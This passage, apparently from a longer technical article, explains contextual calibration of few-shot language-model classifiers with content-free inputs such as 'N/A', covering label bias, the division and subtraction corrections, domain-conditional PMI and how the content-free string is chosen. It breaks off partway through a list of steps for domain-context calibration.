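# Contextual calibration of language model outputs with content-free inputs, and its limits against prompt brittleness

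## How a prompted model classifies, and why it favours some labels

Contextual calibration corrects text classifiers built by prompting a language model. Such a classifier often favours one answer regardless of the text it receives, and rewriting the prompt changes this bias. The method estimates the bias by running the same prompt on a content-free input, such as the string "N/A", and then adjusts every later prediction to remove it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released the year before.

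### From next-word probabilities to a class

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It has no built-in list of classes, so to use it as a classifier, a user writes a prompt whose natural continuation is the name of a class. For film reviews, the template might put each review after "Input:" and the verdict after "Sentiment:". The prompt starts with a few labelled examples, called demonstrations, such as "Subpar acting." with the verdict Negative and "Beautiful film." with the verdict Positive. The review to classify comes last, and the prompt ends right after the final "Sentiment:". This method doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers call it in-context learning or few-shot learning, or zero-shot when the prompt has no demonstrations.

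Each class has a label word that stands for it, here "Positive" and "Negative". The user looks up the probability of each label word as the next token and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which for GPT-3 runs to about 50,000 tokens. Because some probability has gone to those other tokens, the label probabilities do not add up to one, and the user rescales them:

$$\hat p_y = \frac{P(w_y \mid C, x)}{\sum_{y'} P(w_{y'} \mid C, x)}$$

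Here $x$ is the text to classify, $C$ is everything else in the prompt, and $w_y$ is the label word for class $y$. The prediction is the class with the highest $\hat p_y$. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over words that are not labels. Rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the prediction is Positive. With two classes, the prediction is the class whose rescaled probability is above a threshold of 0.5.

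The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first label's probability to the second's, is often easier to work with. It is positive when the model favours the first label, negative when it favours the second, and zero when the two are equally likely. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio, so the log-odds is the same before and after it. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) obtains the log-odds from a single pass through the model.

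The user can choose the label words. Zhao and colleagues wrote 15 prompts for the same film-review task, with label words that include "good" and "bad", "Yes" and "No", and "5" and "0" (for stars). A human reader would treat these as the same question, but the model computes probabilities for different tokens, each of which appeared differently in its training data.

### How much the prompt matters

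A few-shot prompt has a format, which includes the template, the label words and any task description, and a set of demonstrations in a particular order. Prompt brittleness means that predictions or accuracy change because of prompt choices that don't change the task's meaning. *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (2025) lists changes that can cause this, including extra spaces, one colon in place of two, and a new order for the same examples.

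Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by varying one part of the prompt at a time. Their main test used the smallest of three GPT-3 models, with 2.7 billion parameters, on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. They kept the format fixed, drew ten random sets of four demonstrations, and ran all 24 orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Random guessing would give 50%, and 93.4% was close to the best results at the time.

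Their smallest example uses two demonstrations, a complaint about a Disney sequel and praise for a quiet independent film. With the complaint first, the model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. With the same two demonstrations in the opposite order, it classified 51.3% correctly. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on a balanced test set, so the model may have been giving almost every review the same label.

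The prompt's format also affected accuracy. Some of the 15 templates did better than others on average, but accuracy still varied widely with the choice of demonstrations in every template the team plotted. Adding demonstrations did not reliably solve the problem. The variance stayed high even with 16, and on DBPedia, a task of sorting articles into 14 topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) independently found the same sensitivity to order in models of every size they tried. Good orders did not transfer between models.

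These figures are now out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 newer models, most of them small and open, on ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points when they changed the order and 2.3 when they changed the examples. Their results on the news-topic task AGNews can be compared roughly with those of Zhao and colleagues from 2021, since both teams used eight demonstrations. Different sets of demonstrations gave a standard deviation of 7.8 points on the small GPT-3 and 2.6 on the largest, with 175 billion parameters; the newer models averaged 2.8. The comparison is only rough because Zhao and colleagues let the order vary along with the examples, but small models now look about as steady on this task as the largest GPT-3 did. The problem is smaller but remains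 in recent large models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still lose accuracy under changes that preserve a question's meaning.

### Where the lean comes from

Zhao and colleagues traced most of this instability to label bias, which *Beyond Performance* (2024) describes as a tendency to assign higher probability to certain answers regardless of the test input. They identified three sources of this bias in GPT-3.

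Majority label bias is a tendency to predict whichever answer appears most often among the demonstrations. When a prompt for SST-2 held more examples of one class, the small GPT-3 predicted that class far too often. In the extreme case of a single demonstration, the model frequently repeated that demonstration's class, which explains the drop on DBPedia. The bias also appeared when the model had to produce a fact instead of choosing from a list. On LAMA, a set of sentences with a missing last word, such as a person's place of birth, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only 24.7% of the correct answers did.

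One possible reason a model favours some labels is attention, the operation by which it weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention weights add up to one, so more weight on some positions in the prompt leaves less for the others. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context* (2024) tests this explanation with the made-up labels "foo" and "bar". Removing one "foo" demonstration should lower the total weight on the "foo" positions and raise the weight on "bar". On this account, the model favours a frequent label simply because that label occupies more positions.

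The bias also appears when one language model grades another's output, a newer use in which it can do real damage. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject the same answers to questions about videos, changing only the four graded examples in its prompt. With three acceptances to one rejection, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers on one benchmark, against 56.5% for the human consensus, and 83.0% against 63.5% on another. The reverse ratio produced no matching drop (58.0% and 64.0%). They suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so examples skewed towards acceptance add to the lean, while examples skewed towards rejection only cancel it. That may be right, but with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did, which would be surprising if it already leaned strongly towards "Yes". Each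 skewed ratio was also tested with only one set of examples, and the set skewed towards acceptance had a different mix of question types.

Recency bias is a model's tendency to favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt. It can outweigh the bias towards the most frequent label. When three positive demonstrations were followed by one negative (P P P N), the small GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the reviews negative. A balanced prompt with the negatives last (P P N N) also biased it heavily towards Negative. On LAMA, Zhao and colleagues found that the model overused the answers from the first and second demonstrations by 8.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and those from the third and fourth by 14.3 and 16.1.

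Newer models do not follow this pattern as closely. Guo and Yuan gave five models of eight or nine billion parameters equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations, which rules out a majority effect. In one condition the eight examples alternated, starting with a positive and ending with a negative, so a pure recency effect should have favoured "negative", but Llama 3 answered "positive" for 91% of a balanced set of reviews. When the researchers kept the reviews but replaced the labels with the arbitrary words "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 answered "ancient" 98% of the time with alternating examples. When the same examples were grouped by class, it switched to "modern", as did the other four models. Order can evidently reverse which label is favoured, but the last label alone is no longer enough to predict which one that will be.

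The third source, common token bias, is a pull towards words that were frequent in the model's training text, and it does not depend on the demonstrations. On LAMA, GPT-3 often answered with a common entity such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one. In classification, the bias favours labels whose names are common words. DBPedia's topics are equally common in the dataset, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, a label word's frequency in Google's book corpus had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model predicted it when the prompt had no demonstrations. The square of that correlation is about 0.45, so frequency accounts for slightly less than half of the variation between topics.

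Later evidence supports this explanation the least of the three. Guo and Yuan looked at 14 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one label and one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. The model favoured the more frequent word in 7 of them, as expected by chance. The model's bias before it saw any demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 collapsed cases. The label words themselves do bias the model, but measuring that bias on the model in use is a better way to find its direction than counting words in a corpus.

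*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) later sorted these causes differently, separating the effects of the label names and the prompt from the effect of the vocabulary in the task's own texts. *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions usually spread their answers more evenly, but Llama 3.1 8B never chose option "2" in that study's tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

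### A shifted threshold

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the bias they found usually shifts the model's whole output in one direction, which is easier to correct from outside than a bias that scrambles its judgement. Their evidence is a plot of the probability the model gave to "Positive" for 25 random reviews under one sentiment prompt. Most of the reviews, including many negative ones, received high probabilities, so the default threshold of 0.5 produces many false positives and accuracy is 67%. But the positive reviews mostly received even higher probabilities, so raising the threshold to 0.68 separates the two groups well and increases accuracy on the validation set to 94%.

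The model's probabilities already separated good reviews from bad ones, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. In log-odds, a probability of 0.68 corresponds to $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$, so raising the threshold to 0.68 is the same as subtracting 0.75 from the log-odds of every review and leaving the threshold at zero. This suggests how reordering a prompt could sharply reduce accuracy even when the probabilities still separate good reviews from bad. Each order shifts the log-odds by a different amount, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 suits some shifts much better than others.

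The plot covers a single prompt, and the general claim is only that the biases "typically" produce a simple shift, so they may do something worse with some prompts. Finding the 0.68 threshold also required labelled validation data. Someone with four demonstrations and no other labels can't search for the best threshold, so contextual calibration uses a content-free input for its estimate.

### Two senses of calibration

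The word "calibration" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. Zhao and colleagues had measuring instruments in mind: a scale that shows 200 grams with nothing on it needs zeroing before use. They note that this goal is distinct from statistical calibration, which is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration in the statistical sense as

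$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the model's confidence in its prediction. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

Statistical calibration and freedom from label bias are separate properties, and a model can have either one without the other. If 70% of a set of reviews are positive, a model that always gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.7, but its answer doesn't depend on the review. Another model might favour neither label but report a confidence of 0.99 for every answer and be right on only 80% of them. It has no label bias, but it is badly overconfident.

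*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, although it falls short on the easiest tasks. The word "calibration" is most ambiguous in few-shot classification, because *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses it in the statistical sense while also working with label probabilities from a few-shot prompt. The two kinds of calibration also use different remedies. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective for correcting confidence, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which label ranks highest, whereas contextual calibration is meant to change the top label.

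## Computing the correction from a content-free input

Contextual calibration needs the probability that the model assigns to each label when the prompt's test input contains no information. Measuring these probabilities takes only a few extra runs of the model.

### The procedure

The steps below follow Zhao and colleagues, with film reviews as the example.

1. Write the prompt as usual. Its instructions, demonstrations and template stay the same from here on.
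2. Put a content-free input such as "N/A" in the slot for the test review, so that the prompt ends with "Input: N/A" and then "Sentiment:".
3. Read the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" and rescale them.
4. Do the same with other content-free inputs and average the results for each label. The original experiments used three inputs: "N/A", the empty string, and the word MASK in square brackets, which some older models use to mark a hidden word.
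5. Store the averages.
6. For each real review, compute the rescaled label probabilities, divide each one by the stored average for the same label, and predict the label with the largest quotient.

A test set of 1,000 reviews therefore takes 1,003 runs. The stored averages are valid only for the prompt that produced them. New demonstrations, a new order or a new format would change the content-free prediction, so the user has to repeat steps 2 to 5 after any edit. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) compares prompts with the labels in natural and reversed order, so it runs "N/A" once for each order. It also never divides by less than $10^{-10}$, in case the content-free input gives some label almost no probability.

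Zhao and colleagues write the correction as a special case of an affine transformation, a common way to adjust a classifier's outputs:

$$\hat{\mathbf q} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf W \hat{\mathbf p} + \mathbf b), \qquad \mathbf W = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{\mathbf p}_{cf})^{-1}, \quad \mathbf b = \mathbf 0$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf p}$ is the list of rescaled label probabilities for the test input, and $\hat{\mathbf p}_{cf}$ is the stored list of content-free averages. The matrix $\mathbf W$ has $1/\hat p_{cf,y}$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it divides each label's probability by that label's content-free average. Contextual calibration chooses $\mathbf W$ and $\mathbf b$ so that all labels get equal scores on the content-free input, rather than fitting them to labelled data as one normally would.

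With "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." as demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, so $\hat{\mathbf p}_{cf} = (0.618, 0.382)$. Suppose a real review then scores 58% Positive. The uncorrected prediction is Positive. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} \approx 0.939 \;\text{ for Positive}, \qquad \frac{0.42}{0.382} \approx 1.099 \;\text{ for Negative},$$

and the prediction becomes Negative. Rescaling the two quotients to add up to one gives 46% Positive and 54% Negative. The review scored lower on Positive than "N/A" did, so its text must have pushed the model towards Negative. With this prompt, a review now needs more than 61.8% to count as Positive.

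The softmax in the formula exponentiates each score and rescales the results to add up to one. A larger score always gives a larger output, so the softmax cannot change which label comes first, and Zhao and colleagues leave it out when they make predictions. But it does change the probabilities. Suppose the content-free input scores 50% for each label, so there is no bias to remove, and a review scores 99% Positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by 50% gives quotients of 1.98 and 0.02. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 99% again, but a softmax gives 88%. Rescaling is therefore better when a corrected probability is needed as well as a label, and *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) rescales with the same three content-free inputs.

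### The same correction in log-probabilities

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$\log \hat q_y = \log \hat p_y - \log \hat p_{cf,y} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\hat q_y$ is the rescaled quotient. The constant is the same for every label, so it does not affect the ranking. The offset $\log \hat p_{cf,y}$ depends on the prompt but not on the test input. With two labels, only the difference between their offsets matters. In the example, the review has log-odds of $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.323$ in favour of Positive, and "N/A" has $\ln(0.618/0.382) \approx 0.481$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $-0.158$, which is again 46% Positive. Guo and Yuan describe this family of corrections as subtracting a reference point from the log-odds, and the methods differ in where they get it.

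The log form also shows that the correction can be applied to logits, the raw scores that a model computes before it turns them into probabilities. Affine corrections usually act on logits, but Zhao and colleagues used probabilities because OpenAI's interface returned nothing else. A log-probability is a logit minus a term that all tokens share, and that term cancels when one label is compared with another. Someone running an open model can therefore subtract the label words' logits on "N/A" from their logits on the review and get the same prediction.

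With several content-free inputs, the correction depends on whether the probabilities are averaged before or after they are transformed. Suppose three inputs score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on Positive. Averaging the probabilities, as in step 4, gives a new threshold of 0.667, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.704 and averaging the weights $1/\hat p_{cf,y}$ gives 0.752. The three methods give the same threshold when the inputs have the same score, so a large gap between the thresholds suggests that the inputs are not measuring the same thing.

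### What the formula assumes

Dividing by the content-free probabilities is a reasonable thing to try, but it is also a consequence of Bayes' theorem under certain conditions. By the theorem, the model's prediction splits into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, C) \propto p(x \mid y, C)\; p(y \mid C)$$

The factor $p(x \mid y, C)$ is the probability of the text given the label, and $p(y \mid C)$ is a prior, the probability the model gives the label before it has seen any text. In the real task the correct answer splits the same way, into $q(x \mid y)$ and the true class frequency $q(y)$. If the model has the first factor right, so that $p(x \mid y, C) = q(x \mid y)$, then replacing the wrong prior with the right one gives the correct answer:

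$$q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid C)}\; p(y \mid x, C)$$

This rule is much older than language models. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives it as the way to adjust any classifier when the class frequencies change but the texts within each class do not. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) derives it for prompted models. Contextual calibration is the same rule with $p(y \mid C)$ replaced by $\hat p_{cf,y}$ and all the true class frequencies assumed equal.

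*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* also tested whether models get $p(x \mid y, C)$ right. Nobody can check this directly, so the test measured how well the model ranks reviews, using the probability that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one. For GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, given four demonstrations on SST-2, this probability was typically above 95% and changed little with the order and balance of the demonstrations. The F1 score of its predictions, which depends on the threshold, barely reached 80% on average and varied a great deal. This is good evidence that much of the error was in the prior. It is weaker evidence that the model gets $p(x \mid y, C)$ right, because the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If a model's log-odds were twice what the text justified, the ranking would stay the same, but a correction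 for known class frequencies would move the threshold only half as far as it should.

Replacing $p(y \mid C)$ with the content-free prediction is harder to defend. Strictly, the prior is an average over all the texts the model might expect to follow the demonstrations:

$$p(y \mid C) = \sum_x p(x \mid C)\; p(y \mid x, C)$$

Contextual calibration estimates the model's average prediction from its prediction for one unusual string, such as "N/A", or for three. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* objects that nobody had verified that "N/A" is neutral, and that such strings are rare in training text, so a model may respond to them oddly. Its method has the model write 100 new inputs after the same demonstrations, then averages the predictions for those inputs. Other variants also divide the model's predictions by an estimate of the average, but compute the estimate differently. *Mitigating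 Label Biases for In-context Learning* uses predictions for random words from the task's texts, and *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the average prediction over real inputs.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, derive the same formula from a different goal. They look for one weight per label that makes the classifier's average prediction match the class frequencies. Finding the exact weights requires a search over a set of real texts. They avoid the search by replacing an average of ratios with a ratio of averages, which makes each weight proportional to the class frequency divided by the label word's average probability. They then avoid needing the texts by replacing that average probability with the label word's probability on an empty input. Because of these two approximations, dividing by the score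 on an empty input may not make the average prediction match the class frequencies exactly.

### Correcting for known class frequencies

Contextual calibration also assumes that the classes are equally common. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the assumption that a content-free input should ideally give every label the same probability. This is correct for a balanced dataset such as SST-2. But if 70% of the reviews were positive, the best prediction for a blank review would be a 70% probability of Positive, and contextual calibration would instead set that probability to 50%.

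The remedy is to put the true frequencies back. Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, treat contextual calibration as one case of a more general rule:

$$\hat q_y \propto \frac{\pi_y\, \hat p_y}{\hat p_{cf,y}}$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ that the user expects in practice. In log form, the user adds $\log \pi_y$ to each label's score. For the review above, shares of 70% and 30% change the quotients from 0.939 and 1.099 to about 0.657 and 0.330, and the prediction returns to Positive with a probability of 67%. The threshold for Positive drops from 0.618 to 0.41. If the shares are equal, $\pi_y$ cancels and the rule reduces to ordinary contextual calibration.

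The size of the adjustment depends on how uneven the classes are. TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, has six classes. In the test set Estienne and colleagues used, 28% of the questions asked for a description and 2% for the meaning of an abbreviation. Using these true shares instead of equal ones multiplies the odds of "Description" over "Abbreviation" by 14. On this dataset, GPT-2 XL made fewer errors with the true shares than with equal ones, given enough examples to estimate them. On DBPedia, whose topics are evenly sized, shares estimated from fewer than 80 labelled examples were poor enough to make the classifier worse than no correction. When the classes are roughly balanced, equal shares are the safer choice unless the user has a reliable source for the true ones.

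A cruder way to guard against a wrong prior is to remove only part of it. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a model chooses among several options. The system divides by the estimated prior raised to a power $\alpha$, which in log form means subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the offset. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.75, chosen by comparing results with known answers on 230 model-question pairs. In the running example, subtracting three quarters of the offset would still make the review Negative, though narrowly, at 49% Positive. According to the report, even this partial correction lowers accuracy when the true class frequencies are extreme.

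### Division or subtraction

More than one correction gives all labels equal scores on the content-free input. Subtracting the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them, with $\mathbf W$ set to the identity matrix and $\mathbf b = -\hat{\mathbf p}_{cf}$, gives every label a score of zero on that input.

With two rescaled labels the two versions always agree. Write $p$ for the first label's probability on the test input and $c$ for its content-free probability, so that the second label has $1-p$ and $1-c$. Division picks the first label when

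$$\frac{p}{c} > \frac{1-p}{1-c} \iff p(1-c) > c(1-p) \iff p > c.$$

Subtraction picks it when

$$p - c > (1-p) - (1-c) = c - p \iff p > c.$$

Both methods move the threshold from 0.5 to $c$.

With three labels they can disagree. Take a test input that scores $(0.45, 0.38, 0.17)$ with a prompt whose content-free scores are $(0.60, 0.30, 0.10)$:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
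| No correction | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.17 | Class 1 |
| Division | 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.70 | Class 3 |
| Subtraction | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Class 2 |

The probability of class 3 rose from 0.10 to 0.17, a large relative increase but a small absolute one. Bayes' theorem supports division, since the derivation above uses multiplication and division, not subtraction.

Division and subtraction can also disagree when there are only two labels, if the user forgets to rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the model assigns the two label words probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 for "N/A", and 0.06 and 0.03 for a review, because most of the review's probability goes to other words. Division gives 0.20 and 0.15 and picks the first label. Subtraction gives −0.24 and −0.17 and picks the second, although the first label's share of the two labels' total probability rose from 60% for "N/A" to 67% for the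 review.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference on a graph whose axes are the two labels' scores. Division rotates the boundary between the two predictions around the origin, while subtraction shifts it without rotating it. After rescaling, every input lies on the line where the two scores add up to one, and both boundaries cross that line at the same point, so for two labels the methods are more alike than the graph suggests. Zhou and colleagues also point out that dividing by a prior is equivalent to shifting the log-probabilities, so contextual calibration is itself a shift when the axes measure log-probability.

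Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification and subtraction worked better for generated answers. They do not explain the difference, but very rare tokens are a likely cause, because in a generation task such as LAMA, $\hat{\mathbf p}$ covers the whole vocabulary rather than a short list of labels. A token with a probability of one in a billion on the content-free input and one in a million on the real input has a quotient of 1,000. It would beat a correct answer that goes from 1% to 50%, which has a quotient of 50. Under subtraction, the rare token gains almost nothing.

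They corrected only the first token of a generated answer, because in their tasks the first token nearly determined the rest. Once a model has begun the name of an airline with "american", for example, the next word is easy to predict. This shortcut fails for labels such as "very positive" and "very negative", which start with the same word. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* argues that the correction for such labels must cover the whole label. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it, and the user can compute that product for the content-free input too.

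### Surface form competition and domain-conditional PMI

In the same year, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a very similar division for a different reason. They studied multiple-choice questions whose answer options change from one question to the next. One example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on the right idea but spread it over "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and other wordings not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" then gets little of it and can lose to "Puddle". They called this surface form competition, because different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switches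 to "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

Their solution is to score each option by how much the question raises its probability. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this as the logarithm of $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of $P(y)$ with no context at all varied wildly, so they measured it after a short string typical of the task, which they call a domain premise. For the question "The bar closed because", the domain premise is just "because". Domain-conditional PMI chooses the option

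$$\hat y = \arg\max_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Domain-conditional PMI is the same operation as contextual calibration, with the domain premise as the content-free prompt. If the user chose the prompt with "N/A" as the domain premise, the two methods would make identical predictions. In practice, contextual calibration keeps the demonstrations in the denominator, so it also measures the bias from their labels and order. An answer's probability after a bare domain premise such as "because" mostly reflects how common the answer is, and Holtzman and colleagues say their method directly compensates for common token bias. The domain premise also works when every question has its own answers, since the user can score any string after it. Holtzman and colleagues could compare the methods without demonstrations on five classification datasets with GPT-3, and domain-conditional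 PMI scored higher in nine of ten comparisons.

A little algebra shows when the division removes the competition. Let $s(x)$ be the share of an idea's total probability that goes to the wording on the list, so that "Whirlpool bath" gets $s(x)$ times the probability of all the ways to say "bath". The quotient is then

$$\frac{s(x)\, P(\text{idea} \mid x)}{s(x_{\text{domain}})\, P(\text{idea} \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

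If the wording gets the same share with and without the question, $s$ cancels. It also cancels in classification if a label word such as "Positive" always loses a fixed proportion of its probability to "good" or "favourable". If the share depends on the question, some of the competition remains. Even when $s$ cancels, the method still divides by how likely the idea itself is in the domain. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that an option that is the answer to many questions therefore gets an artificially low score.

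Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing questions from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. PMI is symmetric, so the option whose probability the question raises most is also the option that most raises the probability of the question. One can therefore compare how well "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" predict "the bar closed", instead of comparing "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". Every option then predicts the same string, so no wording can take probability from another. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction but left the score at about −12 in the reversed one.

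They conclude that surface form competition is the main reason plain probability does worse than their method, but their results support this only weakly. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, plain probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals for four models, equally well for one and worse for three. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points, against 2.9 for domain-conditional PMI on the original questions. Reversing a sentence can make it less natural, which may hide some of the benefit, but the division may also help for other reasons.

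Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to bound the effect of surface form competition without listing every synonym. If the options together receive 90% of the probability, competing wordings can hold at most the other 10%. If the top option leads the second by more than that, say 55% to 35%, giving the second option the entire remaining 10% would not change the answer. Listing the options in the prompt reduces the probability left for other wordings. With that format and two demonstrations, surface form competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from the instruction-tuned models they tested.

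Whether to divide depends on the prompt format. In their experiments, domain-conditional PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. It usually reduced accuracy for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which did best with the options listed. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, uses the division for three benchmarks when the options are not in the prompt, with "Answer:" as the domain premise, and avoids it on others partly because of the extra computation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) does the same on those three benchmarks.

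## Choosing the content-free input

Once a user has written the prompt, the content-free input is the main thing left to choose. The correction treats whatever the model predicts for that input as the prompt's bias, so any meaning in the input turns into an error. Suppose that, in log-odds, the text of a review contributes $s$ in favour of Positive and the prompt contributes $b$, so that the model's output is $s+b$. If the content-free input contributes $e$ of its own, the measured offset is $b+e$, and the corrected score is

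$$(s + b) - (b + e) = s - e.$$

Calibration removes the prompt's bias but leaves the effect of the content-free input's meaning, $e$, with its sign reversed. If the model treats the input as a mild complaint, $e$ is negative, and the corrected classifier is biased toward Positive.

Correcting with "N/A" seems to introduce a bias of its own. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* reports that GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, leaned slightly towards "positive" on three review datasets after this correction. A longer run of "N/A" made the lean worse, while the same number of random English words did not cause it.

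### Eight strings on two tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested eight strings, and the average of three of them, on two tasks. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Content-free input | SST-2, one demonstration | AGNews, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| MASK in square brackets | 74.5 | 63.8 |
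| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Average of "N/A", MASK and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Every content-free string beat the uncorrected model, but the gain on SST-2 ranged from 2.6 to 12.9 points. The ranking also changed with the task. "The man." came first on SST-2 and third from last on AGNews. "abc" gained 11 points on SST-2 but was the worst choice on AGNews. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the choice matters but that many good choices exist. The results have no error bars, so the small gaps near the top may be due to chance.

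Picking the best string for a task takes labelled data, which the user of a few-shot prompt usually lacks. Averaging several strings avoids this choice. On both tasks the three-string average did better than any of its members, by 4.5 points on SST-2. With two labels, the averaged threshold always lies between the lowest and the highest of the three. If accuracy falls on both sides of one best threshold, the average can beat all three members on a given prompt only when some of them overshoot and others fall short, so that their errors $e$ partly cancel. The AGNews figure slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because Zhao and colleagues chose this average for its result on AGNews and then reused it everywhere else. SST-2 is the fairer test, and the average came within half a point of the best string there.

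*Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) extends averaging to a varied set of "null-meaning" words, phrases and sentences written by GPT-4. It warns that a neutral input is different from a meaningless one, because "the film was average" is neutral but still a verdict. Some of GPT-4's strings, such as "A message without purpose." and "Words without message.", would read as complaints in a slot for film reviews. Strings of symbols avoid that problem but may not suit the prompt. The paper also scored how naturally "It is about ..." follows each string, and the probabilities ranged from 0.9996 for "This is an example sentence." to 0.0008 for a row of slashes.

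A content-free prompt should differ from a real one only in the part that changes between test inputs. For LAMA, Zhao and colleagues tried replacing only the subject of the sentence, as in "N/A was born in". The spacing also has to match, because Guo and Yuan found that a space after the final "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias. A stray space in the content-free prompt could therefore lead to measuring a different prompt's bias.

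### Random words from the task's own texts

A string that is neutral in general can still be a poor reference for a particular task. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* gives the example of a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. The words in such descriptions mostly appear in writing about illness, so the model may lean towards "sick" regardless of what a description means. The paper calls this domain-label bias. The model's output for "N/A" can't reveal this bias because "N/A" contains none of those words.

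The clearest measured case is a nearly balanced set of tweets with the labels "hate" and "neutral". Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between the two. Given random words from the tweets, it put 95% on "hate". The size of the bias is half the summed gaps between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}) \right|$$

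If "no preference" means 50% for each label, the tweets score $\frac{1}{2}(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45$. The largest values were for detecting hate speech, irony or offensive language. Among the sentiment tasks, values were small for film reviews but much larger for financial statements and lines of poetry.

Domain-context calibration builds its content-free inputs from the task's vocabulary:

1. Pool all the words from a set of unlabelled texts.
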